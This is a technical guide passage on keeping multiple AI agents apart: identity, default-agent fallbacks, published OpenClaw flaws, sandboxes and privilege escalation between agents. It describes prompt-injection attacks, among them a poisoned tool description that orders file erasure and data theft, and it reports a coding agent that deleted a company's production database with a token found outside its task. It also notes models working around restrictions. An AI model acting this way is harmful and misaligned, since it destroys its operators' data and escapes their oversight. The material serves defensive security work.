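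When one agent starts another under AIP, the parent generates the child's key pair, so it could keep a copy of the private key and sign as the child. This would give the parent no extra permissions, because a child's permissions are always a subset of its parent's, but an investigator couldn't be sure which of the two had acted.

Prakash accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for long-running services, but argues that it needs dedicated servers and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. Prakash doesn't measure that delay. In SAGA, the Provider took 213 ms to register an agent, including issuing its certificate, which is less than the time for a single model call in Prakash's test (over a second). For most agents, the effort of running the servers is probably a more serious objection than the delay.

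### Official guidance on agent identity

Identity and privilege abuse is the third entry, ASI03, in OWASP's list of leading risks for agentic applications. *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped*, by the security vendor Astrix, says the risk covers attackers who exploit inherited or cached credentials, delegated permissions, or trust between agents. *OWASP ASI03*, by the vendor PointGuard AI, adds that an agent without a distinct identity acts in an "attribution gap" that makes true least privilege impossible. This is true whenever agents with different needs share an identity, because no rule can then apply to one and not the other.

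NIST has not finished its guidance on agent identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to software agents. The proposal received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST summarizes the responses on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still asking for comments.

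In the meantime, NIST's post recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. NIST acknowledges that this is harder for consumer services than for companies. If people give agents their passwords, a shop may not be able to tell an agent from a customer.

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and partners from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises developers to build each agent as "a distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. It advises operators to keep a trusted registry of agents, tie each identity to authorized roles, and refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. It also advises them to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are running.

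For privileged actions, the agencies recommend requiring a fresh cryptographic proof before every call and checking identity and authorization on each request. A fresh proof would prevent the reuse of stolen tokens, which AIP permits. An agent that can read another agent's key could still impersonate it, so the agencies warn against keys that are static, shared between agents or poorly protected.

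Following all of this for three agents on one workstation would take a lot of work for little gain. If the agents run inside one harness process, giving each its own certificate doesn't separate them, because that process can use all three. The developer would do better to have the harness attach each agent's name and to keep the publishing token where only the release agent's tool can reach it. Separate keys become worthwhile once the agents run as separate processes that can't read each other's files, or when a service on another machine has to identify the calling agent.

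## What happens when an agent's identity is missing or ambiguous

An identity binding can fail even if nobody forges a name. Suppose a script on the workstation asks the harness to run the research agent, but a bug leaves the agent's name out of the request. The system must either refuse the request or apply some agent's rules to it. If it applies the release agent's rules, the second premise of the containment argument fails.

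Four different faults can have this result:

| Fault | Example | What the system can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | The request contains no name, or only spaces | The name is missing |
| Unknown | The request names `reserch`, and no agent has that name | No rules exist for the name |
| Misparsed | The request contains the right name, but the software extracts the wrong text from it | Something is wrong, unless the extracted text matches another agent |
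| Wrong agent | The software settles on `release` for a request from the research agent | Nothing, because `release` is a valid name |

An agent name that is valid but wrong is the hardest fault to detect, because every later lookup succeeds. Software that replaces a missing or unreadable name with a default turns the other three faults into this one.

### Four possible responses

A system fails closed if a fault makes it refuse requests, and fails open if a fault makes it allow something it would otherwise have refused. Suppose the research agent may read and write, the coding agent may read, write and run commands, and the release agent may read, run and send. The shared baseline allows reading, writing and running, and reserves sending for the release agent. The release agent is also the default, because the developer set it up first. If a request from the research agent arrives without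 a name, the result depends on the response:

| Response | What the research agent may now do |
|---|---|
| Deny everything | nothing |
| Apply the shared baseline | read, write, run |
| Treat it as the default agent | read, run, send |
| Stop with an error | nothing, because the run ends |

The most dangerous way to handle a request with a missing or ambiguous identity is to treat it as the default agent's. If a web page has hijacked the research agent, that agent can then publish a package without forging anything. The log also records the wrong agent, as it does when a key is stolen.

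Falling back to a default agent makes sense when there is only one agent, since it is always the right one. Once an operator adds a second agent, the fallback can pick the wrong one. In older versions of OpenClaw, a chat message that matched no routing rule went to the default agent, or to the first agent in the list if the operator hadn't chosen a default. The current version uses the fallback only when the operator has configured exactly one agent. With several explicitly configured agents, it rejects a message that matches no rule.

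Denying every request and stopping with an error protect the workstation equally well, but an error lets someone find the fault sooner because it reports the missing name to the calling script. An agent that is denied everything keeps running and may try one forbidden tool after another. A developer can use both methods by raising an error where requests arrive and denying any nameless request that still reaches the enforcement point.

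Both responses stop legitimate work. If an update removes the agent's name from a nightly job, the developer may find in the morning that nothing has run. The baseline looks like a reasonable compromise because it keeps the job running under rules that apply to every agent anyway.

### When the baseline is a safe fallback

Let *B* be the set of actions that the baseline allows on its own, and *E*(*a*) the effective permissions of agent *a*. If a nameless request came from *a*, falling back to the baseline gives it nothing new only if *B* ⊆ *E*(*a*). The system doesn't know which agent sent the request, so this has to hold for all of them:

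*B* ⊆ *E*(research) ∩ *E*(coding) ∩ *E*(release)

The baseline must be at least as strict as every agent's own rules. On the workstation, the only permission all the agents share is {read}, but the baseline *B* is {read, write, run}. The research agent can therefore gain the ability to run commands when its name is missing.

The condition is especially hard to meet when an agent's own rules can only remove permissions, as under intersection. Each *E*(*a*) then lies inside *B*, so *B* lies inside *E*(*a*) only if the two are equal, and the fallback is unsafe if any agent's own rules remove a permission. If agents' own rules only add permissions, *B* lies inside every *E*(*a*) and the fallback is safe. An operator could arrange this in Cedar with a small set of shared permissions, extra permissions for each agent and no agent-specific prohibitions.

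An operator could also write a separate, smaller set of permissions for requests that don't identify an agent. But {read} grants too much access once the policy limits which resources each agent may read. In the workstation's access matrix, no resource is open to all three agents, so the only safe fallback is to grant nothing.

A default agent is safe only if it has no permission that any other agent lacks. If a product needs a default, the operator can use an agent with no tools.

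### CVE-2026-62219

Blank agent names caused a published vulnerability in OpenClaw's webhooks, which are web addresses that outside services can call to start an agent, for example when an email arrives. The caller presents a shared token and can name the agent it wants. The `allowedAgentIds` setting lists the agents that webhooks may start.

OpenClaw's *feat(hooks): add agentId support to webhook mappings*, the code change that introduced this list in February 2026, allowed requests with a blank agent name without checking the list. According to a comment in the code, this was meant to keep existing callers working if they didn't name an agent. One of the accompanying tests confirmed that a request without a name passed even when the list was empty.

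The code treated an unknown name more strictly than a blank one. It replaced the unknown name with the default agent's name and then looked for that name in the list. If the developer had listed only the research agent, the code refused a misspelt name but started the default agent when the name was blank.

The flaw affected versions from 2026.2.12 up to, but not including, 2026.5.26. According to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.12 &lt; 2026.5.26 Authorization Bypass via Blank Agent IDs* (2026), a less trusted caller could get around the restriction with blank agent IDs. VulnCheck rates the flaw medium (6.0 out of 10) on the current version of the standard severity scale and high (7.1) on the previous one. CISA's July 2026 assessment lists no exploitation.

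OpenClaw originally checked what the caller had written, which could differ from the agent that would actually run. It now determines which agent will run before checking the list of allowed agents. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — hooks*, that agent must be on the list even if it is the default. If OpenClaw can't determine an agent, it refuses the request.

Part of the old fallback remains. OpenClaw refuses a call that names an unknown agent directly. But an operator can also write a mapping that sends calls to a particular address to a particular agent, and if the mapping names an unknown agent, those calls still go to the default agent. The list catches this mistake only if it exists and leaves out the default agent.

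OpenClaw's ready-made Gmail mapping names no agent, so strangers' emails go to the default agent unless the operator names another. Each email starts a new conversation by default, but OpenClaw warns that this doesn't restrict the agent's tools or workspace. It advises operators to set up a restricted reader before connecting untrusted mail.

### Names that software misreads

Software often puts an agent's name in a longer string and extracts it later, as OpenClaw does with session keys. A caller who shortened `agent:main:main` to `agent:main` used to reach the default agent without any warning. OpenClaw's *Fix/agent session key normalization* made the two affected functions reject such a key with an error.

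Cleaning up an invalid agent name can hide the error. OpenClaw's tool for starting subagents received the error message "Agent not found: xyz" in the field for an agent's name. The software replaced the characters not allowed in names, producing `agent-not-found--xyz`. That looked like a valid name, so OpenClaw created a workspace folder for an agent that didn't exist, and a chain of repeated scheduled jobs followed.

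The repair, OpenClaw's *fix(agents): add strict format validation to sessions_spawn for agentId*, checks the format of a name before any cleaning. A name may contain only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, must begin with a letter or digit, and can't exceed 64 characters. This catches garbled names but misses unknown names with a valid format, such as the misspelled `reserch`. Another check has to compare the name with the agents that exist or that the operator has approved.

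Gemini CLI's trouble with underscores is a misparsing fault too, although it concerns the names of tool servers and not of agents. The program joins a server's name and a tool's name into one string, and two different pairs can produce the same result:

- server `my_server` with tool `search` gives `mcp_my_server_search`
- server `my` with tool `server_search` gives `mcp_my_server_search`

The server and tool names can't be determined from the string alone. Gemini CLI splits it at the first underscore after `mcp_`, so it reads the server name as `my`. A rule that denies every tool on `my_server` may then match nothing, and the calls go ahead if a broader rule allows them.

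Using hyphens instead of underscores in server names removes the ambiguity, because the first underscore then always marks the end of the name. Gemini CLI also recommends putting the server's name in a separate field of the rule, `mcpName`. An operator should do both, because the program can still combine the fields internally. OpenClaw's session keys avoid this ambiguity because they use colons as separators and an agent's name can't contain a colon.

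### Requests assigned to the wrong agent

Sometimes one part of a program identifies the right agent while another relies on an assumption. Some OpenClaw session keys, such as `telegram:slash:123`, don't contain an agent's name. The running agent's identity could be available from another source, but the code that chose the settings for shell commands used only the key. These settings determine where a command runs, how tightly the system restricts it and whether a person must approve it.

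Suppose the agent `public` needs approval for every command and the default agent doesn't. If the code can't find `public` in the session key and uses the default agent's settings, `public` can run commands without approval. OpenClaw's *fix(exec): apply per-agent exec defaults for opaque session keys* passed the agent's known name along with the key. The code now uses that name if there is one, then any name in the key, and then the default agent. This removed the known cause, but the fault could return if a future caller omits the name and the key doesn't contain one.

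GlueClaw, which connects OpenClaw's agents to Anthropic's `claude` command-line program, had a different bug. According to GlueClaw's *Troubleshooting*, older versions took an agent's name from the last part of its folder path. In OpenClaw's standard layout, that part is `agent` for every agent (the research agent's folder, for example, would be `agents/research/agent`). The code then fell back to `main`, so GlueClaw presented every agent to OpenClaw's tools as `main`.

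A rule that depended on the name would have treated the research agent as `main`. A developer who tested only with `main` would have missed the fault because the answer was, in GlueClaw's words, "coincidentally correct for the default agent".

GlueClaw now reads the name from the session key first. If it has to fall back on the folder path, it uses code that understands the layout. If it still can't determine the name, it no longer guesses `main` and doesn't connect OpenClaw's tools, so the agent can reply but can't use them. The missing tools may puzzle a user, and GlueClaw's guide lists an unresolved name as one possible cause.

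### Empty lists

If an agent's name has no policy attached to it, SafeClaw denies all of that agent's actions. A new agent therefore starts with no permissions, and an agent with a misspelt name gets none either. This default doesn't prevent errors when the software supplies another agent's valid name, because SafeClaw then applies that other agent's policy.

By contrast, OpenClaw's plugin for the messaging service Synology Chat let unauthorized senders through to the agent if the operator's list of permitted users was empty or missing. GitLab's *GHSA-gw85-xp4q-5gp9* (2026) reports this flaw in versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23 and rates it medium (4.3). Version 2026.2.24 fixed it.

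The plugin treated an empty user list as "no restriction", while an operator would reasonably expect it to mean "nobody". If the developer listed two users and later removed both, everyone could reach the agent.

OpenClaw treats empty lists differently depending on the setting. An empty `allowedAgentIds` denies every agent, while leaving the setting out allows all of them. A neighbouring setting, which limits the session keys that webhook callers may choose, imposes no restriction if its list is empty or contains only blanks. Allow lists for tools also block unlisted tools only when they contain at least one entry. A script that fills a list from an unset variable could therefore remove a restriction by accident.

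It would be safer if an empty list always meant "nobody" and operators had to write `*` to allow everyone. The software could then refuse to start when a security setting is missing, but that would break existing installations that omit the setting. OpenClaw lets blank names through because of the same concern. A milder remedy is to show a warning. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists one for webhooks that can start any agent, rated "warning" or "critical" depending on the configuration.

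The whole configuration can also be unusable, for example because of a typo in the file. Since version 2026.3.7, OpenClaw has failed closed when it can't read or validate its configuration. Before that, an invalid file could silently leave it running with permissive defaults.

### Tests an operator can run

These faults occurred in webhooks, chat messages and connecting programs, so an operator should test every route by which requests reach the agents. In each test, the operator can ask an agent to send a harmless file. The operator should first send the request under the release agent's correct name and confirm that it works, because a later refusal could otherwise have an unrelated cause. After each test, the log should show which agent the system identified as the requester.

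1. **Blank.** Leave the name out, then send an empty name, then one made of spaces. All three should produce an error, and no agent should run. Repeat the test with the default agent removed from the list of permitted agents, which is the case that CVE-2026-62219 covered.
2. **Unknown.** Use a name that no agent has, such as `no-such-agent`. Also try `undefined`, which a faulty script may send when a variable has no value. The system should report an unknown agent. A normal reply suggests that the default agent answered, and a new workspace folder suggests that the software created an agent to fit the name.
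3. **Differently capitalised.** Send `Research` in place of `research`. The system may treat them as the same agent or refuse the unfamiliar spelling, but every component must do the same. If the harness ignores capitals and the policy doesn't, the harness runs the research agent while the policy fails to find the research agent's restrictions.
4. **Renamed.** In a test copy of the system, change `research` to `reader` in the harness's settings and leave the policy alone. The agent should lose its permissions or fail to start. In Gemini CLI, a denial whose `subagent` field names `research` doesn't apply to `reader`, and a shared permission may take over. Then create a new agent called `research` and check whether it picks up the old agent's rules.

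In OpenClaw, `openclaw sandbox explain --agent research` prints the sandbox settings in force for the `research` agent and shows whether its sandbox tool lists come from its own settings, the shared settings or the defaults. To see whether the agent has lost its own restrictions in the renaming test, an operator can run the command before the test and again afterwards with the new name.

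## Keeping agents apart on the same machine

The containment argument's third premise is that every effect passes a check that the agent cannot alter or avoid. A harness that can identify the calling agent can check each tool call, but the effects happen later, when the tool runs. A shell command can start almost any program on the machine, and that program's actions do not pass through the harness as tool calls.

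### What a check on tool calls misses

OpenClaw warns that an agent denied the `write` tool can still change files through a shell. For example, if the agent calls `exec`, the tool for shell commands, with `echo "x" > login.py`, the enforcement point allows the call because `exec` is on the allow list, and the shell overwrites the file.

A harness that reads each command before running it can tell what `echo` will do, but `python build.py` doesn't reveal what the script does, and the agent may have written the script a minute earlier. OpenClaw can require a person's approval for shell commands, but acknowledges that an approval doesn't account for everything an interpreter might load. It describes approvals as guardrails and recommends sandboxes and separate hosts for strong boundaries.

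A harness can also apply its check too early. Before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw could add tools from bundled servers to an agent's set after the eight-step policy filter had finished, so the agent could end up with a tool that the filter should have removed (CVE-2026-44998). According to Rapid7, tools added this way bypassed profiles, allow and deny lists, owner-only restrictions, and the policies for sandboxes and subagents.

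The operating system can check permissions when a program tries to open a file or a network connection. Programs can open either only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block the attempt whether it comes from `echo`, a Python script or a program that the script downloaded.

### Five ways to separate agents

How much the kernel can do depends on how the operator runs the agents. This table shows what two agents on one computer share under five arrangements:

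| Arrangement | Memory | Files | Stored credentials | Network | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One process | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Separate processes, one account | Separate, unless one may debug the other | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Separate accounts | Separate | Shared only where file permissions allow | Separate if each is in a private file | Shared | Shared |
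| Containers | Separate | Only folders mounted in both | Only those given to both | Separate if configured | Shared |
| Virtual machines | Separate | Only folders exposed to both | Only those given to both | Separate if configured | Separate |

Within one process, only the harness's code keeps the agents apart. A model can't read memory by itself, but a faulty plugin could expose one agent's conversation or keys to another. Running the agents in separate processes prevents that leak but does little else to keep them apart. On the workstation, every shell command still runs under the developer's account, so an agent with a shell can read any file the developer can, including the publishing token if it is stored in a file.

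If each agent runs under its own account, the operating system can enforce much of the access matrix. The research account owns the notes folder, and the coding account may read it. The coding account owns the repository, and the release account may read it. Only the release account can open the file that holds the publishing token. If a hijacked coding agent runs `cat` on that file, the kernel denies the read. Separate accounts also let attestation distinguish the agents.

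The developer then has to either run a separate harness under each account or let one harness start commands under all of them. The second option is more convenient, but anyone who takes over that harness gets access to all three accounts.

Android already keeps apps apart on a very large scale. It normally gives each installed app its own Linux user account, so one app can't open another's private files. Android's designers assumed that any app might be hostile to the others, and the same assumption is right for an agent that reads strangers' web pages. But most apps don't need each other's private files, while the coding agent needs the research agent's notes, so separating agents takes more decisions about what to share.

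File ownership can't enforce the matrix's "Public web" column, because any account can normally open a network connection. Containers can, since each can have its own network as well as its own view of the files. But containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug could let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtualisation software to reach the host. Virtual machines also use more memory and start more slowly. Accounts or containers are probably enough for one developer's three agents. A service that runs strangers' code has more reason to use virtual machines.

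None of these arrangements protects what the operator shares on purpose. If two virtual machines mount the same notes folder, a hostile note can still pass from one agent to the other. Cline's hijackable agent and its release workflow were also separate, except for a cache they shared.

### File and network rules in OpenShell

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, each with its own policy file. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes how it applies the policy before the agent starts:

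1. A supervisor program puts the sandbox on a private network, where the only machine it can reach is a proxy.
2. The sandbox process switches from a privileged account to an ordinary one.
3. It applies file rules using Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel since version 5.13.
4. It blocks certain requests to the kernel, such as those for reading another process's memory.

Landlock lets a program give up access to files before it runs something less trusted. The restriction also covers every program it starts afterwards, and none of them can lift it. An OpenShell policy lists the folders the agent may read and those it may also change, and the agent can't access any other path. Unlike file ownership, Landlock can give two agents under one account different access.

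The proxy enforces a network allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. For each connection, it identifies the calling program and checks whether a single policy entry permits that program to reach that host and port. A policy can therefore let the installer `pip` reach the Python package index but block `curl` from reaching it. The proxy blocks any other connection and shows the request to the operator. If the operator approves it, the permission lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so a hasty approval can stay in force for a long time.

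An allowlist works better for the release agent, which needs to reach one registry, than for the research agent, which needs the open web. NVIDIA warns that data could leak through any permitted destination. Because the research agent can reach so many destinations, the developer has to protect secrets by keeping them out of its sandbox.

For some destinations, OpenShell can also check each web request's method and path. An example in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets an agent read from all of GitHub's programming interface but gives it full write access to only one repository. The same example allows POST requests to GitHub's address for GraphQL, a query language for online services. GraphQL requests to read data and to change it can both use POST at that address, so this rule allows both. OpenShell has a separate inspection mode that can distinguish between them.

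Two of OpenShell's defaults leave gaps in premise 3. If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, the sandbox starts without the file restrictions and logs a high-severity warning, unless `hard_requirement` is set, which prevents it from starting. By default, the proxy also forwards web requests that violate the rules and only logs the violations. NVIDIA recommends using this default to learn what an agent needs, then switching to `enforce`. If a developer forgets to switch, an agent could publish a package despite a rule against it.

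NVIDIA's promotional page *Which agent sandbox enforces individual least-privilege policies per agent* (2026) states that OpenShell has no global permission state, but OpenShell's documentation describes one. An operator can set a global policy, which applies in full to every sandbox, and OpenShell rejects changes to individual policies until someone deletes the global one. On the workstation, setting a global policy would bring back the common policy that let a web page publish software. The command `openshell settings get`, followed by a sandbox's name, shows which policy is in force.

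### OpenClaw's sandboxes

Once an operator turns on sandboxing in OpenClaw, a scope setting determines how many containers there are:

| Scope | Containers | What can pass between conversations |
|---|---|---|
| `agent` (default) | One for each agent | Files in the container, among one agent's conversations |
| `session` | One for each conversation | Only folders mounted from outside |
| `shared` | One for all agents | Files in the container, among all agents |

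With the `shared` scope, which also ignores an agent's own container settings, the research agent could read files that the coding agent left behind.

A separate setting controls access to the agent's own working folder. According to OpenClaw's *Workspace access*, the default, `none`, hides that folder and gives the sandbox a private one where tools can read and write. The value `ro` makes the agent's folder visible but read-only, and `rw` makes it writable. An operator who chooses `session` to keep conversations apart should avoid `rw`, because every container would mount the same writable folder. For this reason, OpenClaw lowers `rw` to `ro` when a guest's user role requires a sandbox.

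Operators can also weaken the container's isolation themselves. Any folder they mount is visible inside the container and writable unless they specify otherwise. OpenClaw warns that mounting Docker's control socket, which programs use to manage containers, effectively gives the sandbox control of the host. Elevated mode runs shell commands outside an ordinary sandbox, by default on the host. Operators can restrict who may use it or turn it off for a particular agent, and an agent that reads strangers' text has little need for it.

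An agent can also use files to attack the host from inside a container. Git, the program that manages the repository, can run helper programs when it processes files. If an agent could change which helpers Git uses, it could get Git to run one of its choosing on the host. For projects that OpenClaw manages in Docker or Podman containers, the host's Git uses a trusted configuration that prevents this. The agent works on a private copy of the source that leaves out the host's credential helpers. OpenClaw publishes the finished changes from outside the container, so the agent never needs the host's credentials.

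### One gateway, one trust boundary

Each OpenClaw agent has its own store of credentials, but an agent without a credential of its own can fall back on the main agent's. If the developer deletes the research agent's key for some service to cut off its access, the agent may then use the main agent's key, which could have wider rights. Default agents and blank names create the same problem, where a missing setting gives one agent permissions meant for another. To be sure of a restriction, the operator has to check which credential the agent actually uses.

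By default, an OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can also list, read and search the sessions of every agent on the gateway. A sandboxed agent can search only its own session and those it started, but agents outside a sandbox can still read its transcripts. An operator can narrow this access with a setting that applies to the whole gateway, not to one agent.

OpenClaw defends these defaults by saying that it supports "one trust boundary per gateway", meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. For users who might attack each other, it recommends separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. It treats anyone who can change the gateway's files as a trusted operator. An agent with an unsandboxed shell under the gateway's account can normally change those files, whatever limits OpenClaw puts on the configuration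 tools.

OpenClaw's advice is about hostile users, but its reasoning also applies to a hijacked agent, which acts for a hostile outsider. The workstation's research agent therefore shouldn't share a gateway with the release agent. The developer could run the release agent behind its own gateway, under an account that owns the publishing token. This adds a second program to update and configure, but that seems worthwhile because the release agent is the only one that can publish software to other people.

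### AgentBound

Many tools run in MCP servers, which often have all the rights of the account that started them. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, built a system that puts each server in its own container. It borrows the idea of declared permissions from Android:

1. The server comes with a manifest, a file that lists general capabilities such as reading files or using the network.
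2. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specific permissions within those capabilities, such as one folder or one web address.
3. The container exposes only the approved folders and settings, and its firewall blocks other network destinations.

In one example, an agent writes documentation for a code base using a file server and a web server. An attacker alters a tool's description to make the model erase each file it reads and send the contents to a hostile site. The model tries to do both, but the file server can't write to the source code and the web server can't reach the site.

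The team had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers. Most didn't reply. Of the 21 who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest as it was, which is where the paper's 80.9% figure comes from. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The automatic versions matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%), but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors were missing capabilities, which are more likely to break a tool than to expose the machine because the container denies anything unlisted.

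To test security, Bühler and colleagues ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked all the attacks involving eight of them and some involving a ninth. The five failures included a poisoned clock tool whose description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The payments went through another server that had permission to make them. The researchers had written or checked the manifests themselves, so the tests show what the container can enforce, not how well a hurried user would set permissions.

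The container added a few hundred milliseconds to server startup and less than one millisecond, on average, to each later operation, so the slowdown is unlikely to deter people from using it.

AgentBound confines tool servers rather than agents, so it doesn't cover a shell built into the harness. If the research and coding agents use the same running file server, they also get access to the same folders. A developer who wants different limits has to start a separate copy of the server for each agent.

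AgentBound's firewall is also coarser than OpenShell's proxy. It looks up the IP addresses of the permitted hosts once, at startup, and allows connections to those addresses. Many websites share an address, so a rule meant for one site may also allow others.

### Restrictions lost in a credential

A machine's own controls don't extend to remote services. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues the agent a credential that omits these limits and only authorizes its holder to send mail. If the agent sends something to Bob, the mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the message. This violates the user's policy even though each component has followed its own rules.

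Zhou and Zhang state the condition for avoiding this:

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. *E* gives the effects those controls allow, α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. So the policy must permit everything the controls allow. The example fails this condition because the controls allow "mail to Bob" and the policy doesn't. The controls may still block some actions the policy permits, since this prevents some useful work but doesn't break any restriction.

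The workstation could fail this test. If the developer's rule is "publish this package" but the token can publish every package the developer owns, the release agent can do more than the rule allows. The developer can ask the registry for a token limited to one package, if the registry offers one. Otherwise, a small program can hold the token, check the package's name and make the request for the agent. This works only if the agent can't read the token and use it to contact the registry directly.

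Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with an "effect contract" listing what data the tool may send, who may receive it, and what the tool may change. An enforcement point could compare the contract with the policy before a call. The contract has to be updated whenever the tool's effects change. For example, if an update makes a tool forward data to another company, the tool's effects may no longer fit the policy even though its name and arguments are the same.

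### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding product, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, whose account is reported in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

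It needed a credential to do that, and according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, and Crane hadn't known that it could also delete volumes. The agent used it in a single web request. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and the newest other backup Crane could find was three months old.

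Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, doesn't name the customer, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* identifies it as PocketOS. Abdelwahab confirms that the token was long-lived, was stored on the user's machine, and gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API that the agent called deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

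Railway checked the token, found it valid and carried out the request, so the agent didn't bypass any access control. Whoever created the token intended it only for domains, but that restriction wasn't part of the token, so it was lost in the same way as "mail only Alice".

A sandbox might have prevented the deletion. File rules could have hidden the token if its file was outside the folders the agent needed. A network allowlist would have helped only if the staging work didn't require access to Railway. A rule that filters requests by HTTP method and path could have missed the deletion, because it was a GraphQL request sent by POST.

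A narrower token would have been better, but it might not have prevented the deletion. Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. As Abdelwahab describes them, these limits control where a token works but not what it can do there. A token created to manage the production system's domains might still have been able to delete its database. A token limited to staging would have protected production, as long as the agent found no other token.

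Railway now also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, so nobody has to store a token on disk. This doesn't help while an old token is still in a file. OpenShell similarly lets agents use language models without having the keys, because its gateway adds the key to each request outside the sandbox. Hiding the token isn't enough for a service like Railway, because the agent can still delete the database if a proxy adds an unrestricted token to every request the agent makes.

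To find this problem before an agent does, an operator can use the agent's own shell to list the environment variables, search the readable files for tokens, and try to reach a host that the policy forbids. Running these checks from the operator's account wouldn't show what the agent can find.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

PocketOS had also given its agent written safety rules, which didn't stop the deletion. Some researchers nevertheless want agents to have a larger role in access control. In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose treating access control as a cognitive ability of the agent rather than an external gate.

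For example, a senior manager who asks for a summary of a confidential financial report gets the figures and the clients' names. A junior analyst who makes the same request gets a general overview without the names. The system considers each person's role, their relationship with the agent, the setting and the purpose of the request.

This addresses a weakness of the controls described so far. Landlock can allow or block an agent's access to the report, but it can't filter out the sentences a junior analyst shouldn't see. Blocking access would leave the analyst with nothing, even though a safe summary exists.

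An attacker who controls the agent's reasoning also controls any access decision that the reasoning makes. Li and colleagues propose having a separate engine make these decisions, because the main model is vulnerable to prompt injection and shouldn't be responsible for its own security. They also consider building the engine into the agent's model to make it faster, which would give up some of that separation. Their paper reports no experiments.

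The evidence for external checks is stronger but still limited. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the Open Agent Passport, which applies fixed rules before each tool call. With a strict policy, it cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. Its developers assume that nobody has compromised the enforcement software (premise 3). An agent could undermine that assumption even without an attacker. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

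The two approaches can work together if the agent's judgement can only remove permissions. The operating system and the remote services limit what the agent can access, and a model decides what to withhold within that limit. In the financial example, an agent serving the junior analyst would run in a sandbox containing a version of the report without the clients' names. The model could still decide how much of that version to reveal, but it couldn't leak the names even if someone tricked it into revealing everything.

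## When one agent starts or instructs another

Accounts, sandboxes and separate credentials limit what an agent can do itself, but not what it can get another agent to do. The containment argument's fourth premise is that no agent can borrow another agent's permissions. A hijacked agent can try to borrow them by sending a request to an agent with broader permissions, or by starting a new agent with looser limits than its own. Agents divide up ordinary work in the same two ways, so an operator can't forbid both without disrupting that work.

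### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The same folder held a file of billing records. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place to put debugging output. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

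The compiler was acting as the user's deputy but also held a permission of its own. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, when it should have checked whether the user could. The compiler had no way to specify that it was opening this file on the user's authority.

On the workstation, the release agent can become the deputy. Suppose a web page hijacks the research agent, which can't publish or read the publishing token. The research agent messages the release agent that the new version is ready and should go out, and the release agent calls its publishing tool. The harness correctly attributes the call to the release agent, whose policy allows it. The web page has caused the publication even though the first three premises all hold.

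Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this attack on several multi-agent frameworks in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. An agent without a sensitive tool sent a message to a trusted agent that had it, and the trusted agent used the tool. The sender can be malicious from the start, for example if a user installs it from a third party without seeing its instructions, or it can be an ordinary agent that has read hostile text. The attack worked both when agents broadcast messages to everyone and when they wrote to each other directly.

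### What a child agent inherits

Starting a child with looser limits works only if the harness allows it. The file that defines a child agent can leave out its permission setting, or set one that is tighter or looser than the parent's. Three harnesses handle these cases differently:

| Child's setting | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Takes the main conversation's mode | Takes the parent's sandbox mode | Stays within the parent's limits |
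| Tighter | Ignored if the main conversation is in a permissive mode | Applies, unless the user has changed permissions during the session | Applies |
| Looser | Applies in part | Applies, unless the user has changed permissions during the session | Refused or cut back, unless the operator has granted an exception |

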